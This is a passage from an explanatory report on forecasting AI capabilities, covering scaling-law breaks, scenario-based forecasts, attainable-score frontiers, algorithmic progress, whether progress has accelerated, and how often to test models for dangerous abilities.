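| 192 for large language models | 4.1% | 10.0% | 2.7% |
| 16 with double descent | 9.1% | 4.7% | 3.4% |

The BNSL did well on double descent, which M4 cannot express, but badly on the 192 curves for large language models, where M4's error was less than half the BNSL's. The network was best in all four rows, and its advantage in the quality of the range was largest on double descent. It typically gave the true results nearly four times as much probability density as a Bayesian version of the BNSL did. When the data ended on a rising segment, the BNSL forecast an endless rise, while the network forecast an eventual fall at an uncertain point.

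The results are less encouraging for mathematics. None of the datasets is a mathematics benchmark, and the closest is probably the small group of BIG-Bench curves. On those curves, the network's central forecast had an error of 2.0%, worse than the BNSL's 1.6% and M3's 0.9%, but the network assigned the true results more probability than any other method that produced a range.

Allowing for more shapes can also make some forecasts less accurate. When Lee and colleagues added rising segments to the simulated curves, the error on double descent fell from 5.1% to 3.3%, but the error on the language curves rose from 1.5% to 1.9%. The language curves were simple, and the extra possibilities seem to have made them harder to predict.

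The network's training did not cover every kind of break. For simulated curves that fall with breaks, the researchers made the cut only in the last segment, so the training data included no falling curves that broke after the cut. They chose this because almost anything could happen after such a break, and the ranges would have become too wide to be useful. The published range therefore mostly leaves out the possibility that a falling curve will break again. But a single M4 segment can start flat and then drop, and the researchers cut those curves anywhere, so the network can assign some probability to a rise in accuracy that has not begun. That probability depends on the mix of simulated curves, which had nothing to do with mathematics.

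A range can also help a developer decide which model to train next. In another experiment, the researchers started with four points on each curve and repeatedly added the point where the network's prediction was most uncertain. Its forecasts improved steadily and were much better overall than those of the other methods. This suggests training models at the sizes where the forecast is most uncertain instead of spacing them evenly.

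### A constructed example with three scenarios

A forecaster can do something similar by hand. In this invented example, the largest model on a ladder solves about 1% of a benchmark's problems, no more than a model with a tenth of its compute. The developer wants to know how models with 10 and 100 times the compute will score.

The forecaster considers three scenarios: accuracy doesn't rise before compute has grown a thousandfold, it starts to rise before compute has grown tenfold, or it starts to rise when compute is between 10 and 1,000 times its current level. Once the rise begins, each tenfold increase in compute halves the share of wrong answers. In the two scenarios with a rise, the break is equally likely to fall anywhere in that scenario's range of compute, measured on a logarithmic scale.

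| Scenario | Weight | Accuracy at 10 times the compute | Accuracy at 100 times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rise | 20% | 1% | 1% |
| Rise within the next tenfold | 30% | 1–50% | 50–75% |
| Rise later | 50% | 1% | 1–50% |
| Average of all outcomes | | 9% | 27% |
| Median | | 1% | 13% |
| Range containing the middle 80% | | 1–37% | 1–69% |

To see where the figures come from, let $s$ be the number of tenfold increases between the break and the model being forecast. Its accuracy is $1 - 2^{-s}$. If the break comes within the next tenfold, $s$ lies between 1 and 2 for the larger model, so its accuracy lies between 50% and 75% and averages 64%. If the rise comes later, there is an even chance that it will not have started by then, and the average is 14%. Weighting the scenarios gives

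$$0.2 \times 1\% + 0.3 \times 64\% + 0.5 \times 14\% \approx 27\%.$$

That average would be misleading on its own. The larger model has a 45% chance of still being at the floor and a 30% chance of solving more than half the problems, but only about a 10% chance of scoring within 10 points of 27%. A forecaster should publish the scenarios or the whole distribution, because a single number hides that the outcome depends mainly on where the break falls.

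The weights are judgements that could be informed by hinted scores, how earlier ladders behaved on similar benchmarks and progress on easier problems, but the flat accuracies do not determine them. With weights of 50%, 10% and 40%, the average for the larger model falls from 27% to 13%, and its chance of solving more than half the problems falls from 30% to 10%. If two reasonable sets of weights lead to different decisions, the data are not yet good enough to base the decision on.

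Training the intermediate model would remove much of the uncertainty. If the model with 10 times the compute also scores 1%, an early rise is practically ruled out, and the average forecast for the larger model drops to 11%. If it scores 30%, the rise has begun, and halving its 70% error gives a forecast of 65%. The intermediate run takes a tenth of the compute of the final one, so it would often be worth doing even if the developer had planned to skip that size.

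### When the whole field is changing its recipes

A ladder forecasts how one recipe will perform. Policymakers and investors usually want to know what anyone could achieve with a given amount of compute, which also depends on methods that other developers use. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) estimated this from the scores of about 7,000 models, most of them modified versions of openly available ones.

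For each benchmark they fitted a curve that about 98% of models with a given amount of pretraining compute fall below. They avoided the very highest scores because unusual models would have had too much influence. The curve is a sigmoid,

$$q(z) = y_0 + L\,\sigma(a + \beta z),$$

where $z$ is the base-10 logarithm of pretraining compute, $y_0$ is the floor, $y_0 + L$ is the ceiling and $\beta$ is not allowed to be negative. An ordinary fit would run through the middle of the points. To push the curve up to the edge, the researchers penalised it about 0.98 per point of accuracy when a model scored above it and 0.02 when a model scored below. With a penalty 49 times larger on one side, the best curve leaves roughly one model in 50 above it.

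They then tested whether the limit was stable by fitting it to models from one period and checking it against models from the next. On four of six benchmarks, the share of new models below the curve stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%. In mathematics, the limit kept rising. On MATH Level 5, the hardest problems in MATH, more new models than expected beat the old curve, particularly in the earliest comparison.

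In a separate fit that included release dates, the best attainable score on MATH Level 5 for a model with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam questions, it rose from 15% to 52%. Better training methods raised mathematics scores much more, while larger models kept a clear advantage on MMLU-Pro, which depends more on knowledge.

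This also shows how quickly a compute-based forecast can go out of date. When Zhang and colleagues fitted one curve to models from all periods, it gave an attainable accuracy of 54% on MATH Level 5 at $10^{24}$ FLOPs, which is about the compute needed to train a 13-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens. By the end of the period, the best models trained with that much compute could apparently score around 94%, so a forecaster who used the 54% figure would probably underestimate what a new model can attain.

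The researchers compared periods only where their compute ranges overlapped. This tested whether the curve was stable over time, but not whether it extrapolated to larger models, where a break might appear. The horizontal axis also leaves out compute used for reinforcement learning and for generating answers. The curve is most useful for monitoring new models. If many more than 2% of them exceed it, methods have improved and the old forecast needs replacing.

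### Methods that work better at larger scale

Zhang and colleagues found that newer models raised the limit on MATH Level 5 at high compute, but only slightly at low compute. This may be because some methods help large models more than small ones.

Researchers measure a method's benefit by its compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which the old method would need more compute to match the new one. Suppose the avoidable loss is $A\,C^{-\alpha}$ with the old method and $A'\,C^{-\alpha'}$ with the new one. Setting the two equal gives a gain of

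$$G(C) = \left(\frac{A}{A'}\right)^{1/\alpha} C^{\,\alpha'/\alpha - 1}.$$

If both methods have the same exponent, the gain is the same at every scale, so a small test is enough to measure it. If the new method has a larger exponent, the gain grows with compute.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the progress in pretraining efficiency to two changes whose gains grow with compute: the switch from the older LSTM network design to the transformer, and the switch from the scaling advice of Kaplan and colleagues to Chinchilla's. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives the paper's estimates. The transformer's gain over the LSTM was about sixfold at $10^{15}$ FLOPs and 28-fold at $10^{17}$, roughly doubling with each tenfold increase in compute. Chinchilla's advice made almost no difference at $10^{20}$ FLOPs but gave a gain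 of tenfold or more at the largest scales.

A developer who had tested Chinchilla's advice only at $10^{20}$ FLOPs could reasonably have rejected it. Small-scale tests can also lead a developer to adopt a recipe that does worse at larger scales. Forethought cites a paper in which filtering the training data helped at low compute but hurt at high compute. A forecaster comparing two recipes should therefore test each at several scales and compare the slopes, even if one recipe has been better at every scale tested.

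Scale-dependent methods also make it harder to forecast how fast methods will improve. According to the same estimates, training became about 21,400 times more efficient between 2017 and 2025 at the compute levels developers used, but only 155 times more efficient at a fixed $10^{18}$ FLOPs. Efficiency therefore doubled about every 7 months by the first measure and about every 13 months by the second. A forecaster who assumes a 7-month doubling and then adds the growth of compute separately would count part of that growth twice. Both figures are rough, because the experiments used small models and the larger gains are extrapolations.

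These estimates concern pretraining loss, and it is less clear whether reinforcement learning on mathematics behaves the same way. Forethought considers it likely, since training can only strengthen successful attempts if the model sometimes succeeds, but finds no conclusive evidence. If this is right, a model has to solve some problems before reinforcement learning helps much. Its curve could then steepen both because it has started to solve problems and because reinforcement learning has started to help at about the same scale.

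### Has progress over time sped up?

Many forecasts extend a trend over calendar time, which avoids predicting compute and methods separately. A bend in such a trend can make a forecast as wrong as a break in a scaling law can, although the two are different.

Most individual benchmarks saturate too quickly for this purpose, tending to last only one to three years according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index (ECI) combines nearly 40 benchmarks into one scale. *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, an Epoch AI analysis of data up to December 2025, found that the best ECI score rose by 8.3 points a year until April 2024 and by 15.5 points a year afterwards. The 90% interval for the speedup was 1.3 to 3.1 times, and the interval for its date ran from March 2023 to August 2024. The trend was based on only 17 record-setting models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper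 behind the index, also found a break in April 2024, with progress 1.95 times as fast afterwards, just short of the paper's own threshold of 2 for detecting an acceleration.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) provides a better test, because it compares eight curve shapes by how well they predict later results. One of its four measures is an index of mathematics alone, built from MATH Level 5, FrontierMath, practice AIME problems and other competitions. The index gives each model an ability $\theta$ and each problem a difficulty $b$ and a steepness $a$, and assumes that the model solves the problem with probability

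$$\sigma\bigl(a(\theta - b)\bigr).$$

A model that solves hard problems gets a higher score than one that solves the same number of easy ones, and the scale can continue after the easier benchmarks saturate.

Progress sped up on the mathematics index, the ECI and METR's time horizon. METR, which evaluates AI systems, defines the time horizon as the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. Two straight lines described these three measures best, one for reasoning models and one for other models. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Progress did not speed up on the fourth measure, which is based on a set of machine-learning tasks called WeirdML. WeirdML gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, and there was little data from before reasoning models.

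In an update using data from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI estimates that ECI scores are rising by 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for others. It forecasts that a record-setting model released on 1 January 2027 will score about 170, with a 90% range of 166 to 176. The range accounts for uncertainty in the scores and the scatter of models around the trend line, but it assumes that the line stays straight.

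Some researchers think the trend is about to flatten. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fits separate S-curves for base-model abilities and reasoning to METR's data. It places the inflection point for base models just after OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, and predicts that reasoning will reach its inflection point soon. Capabilities would then plateau unless there were another advance as large as reasoning. But the paper evaluates its curves by how well they fit existing data, and a close fit to early data is weak evidence of how high a plateau will be.

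Later results have not shown the predicted plateau. The best ECI score rose by more than six points between February and June 2026. Globaia reports that METR's time horizon had reached roughly 17 hours by April, though METR considers measurements above 16 hours less reliable. Globaia also reports that METR estimated in November that progress at Anthropic had about doubled.

Whether there was a second speedup in 2026 depends on the measure. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* uses Anthropic's version of the ECI to argue that Claude Mythos Preview may mark the start of a faster trend. Epoch AI fits a single straight line to all reasoning models on its version. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd guesses that Anthropic's version contains more coding and agentic tasks, while mathematics has more influence on the top scores in Epoch AI's. If so, a speedup in programming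 could appear clearly in Anthropic's index and only faintly in Epoch AI's.

Searching for the best break date makes a break look more certain than it is, because some date will always fit best. *TasteVal* (2026), which measures models' judgement in choosing experiments, tried every break date that left at least three models on each side and kept the best. One of its measures had doubled every 14 months before December 2025 and every 3 months since. Repeating the search in each resampled dataset gave an interval of 1.7 to 5.0 months for the new doubling time, compared with 2.3 to 4.8 months when the date was held fixed. The break also appears when the measure is plotted against the ECI instead of time, so a general speedup in capabilities does not fully explain it.

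The 2024 speedup in mathematics and programming seems real, since several curve comparisons support it and it coincides with a known change in methods. Its size is uncertain by a factor of about two. Epoch AI cautions that other abilities may not have sped up as much, because answers in mathematics and programming are easy to check automatically, which makes both fields natural targets for reinforcement learning.

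### Testing for dangerous abilities at fixed steps of compute

A developer worried about dangerous abilities might test its models each time training compute grows by a fixed factor. The amount of warning this gives depends on the shape of the curve. The table shows what tests at every fourfold increase would find on the gradual and sharp curves from the earlier worked example, which both break at 1,000.

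| Compute at the test | Success rate, gradual break | Success rate, sharp break |
|---|---|---|
| 44 | 4% | 0% |
| 175 | 15% | 0% |
| 700 | 41% | 0.3% |
| 2,800 | 74% | 64% |

With the gradual break, the developer has several tests' warning before the ability arrives. With the sharp break, the success rate rises from almost zero to 64% between one test and the next. If the developer had decided to add safeguards at a 20% success rate, models would reach that rate at a compute of about 1,240, but the developer would not test again until 2,800.

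Smaller steps between tests help. After the test at 700, the next test would show a success rate of 29% with a twofold step, but only 2.3% with a 25% step, followed by 12% at the test after that. However, covering the same fourfold range in 25% steps would take about six tests instead of one. Lowering the alarm threshold helps less, because a threshold low enough to go off at 0.3% would also go off after a few lucky guesses.

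Testing at fixed steps can reliably catch an ability the model already has, provided the testers try hard enough to bring it out, but a model that lacks the ability in one test may gain it before the next. A developer can reduce this risk by also testing every model before anyone uses it, including inside the company. Fine-tuning the model on the dangerous task or giving it hints may reveal a rise in ability earlier, for the same reasons these methods help with GSM8K.

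Testing only after set increases in training compute also misses improvements that need little of it. For example, a rule based on fourfold increases would not have required a new test after the reinforcement learning that produced DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Longer reasoning, more attempts per problem and better tools add no training compute. A testing schedule should therefore also require a new test whenever the developer changes the training method, the tools or the limit on answering time.
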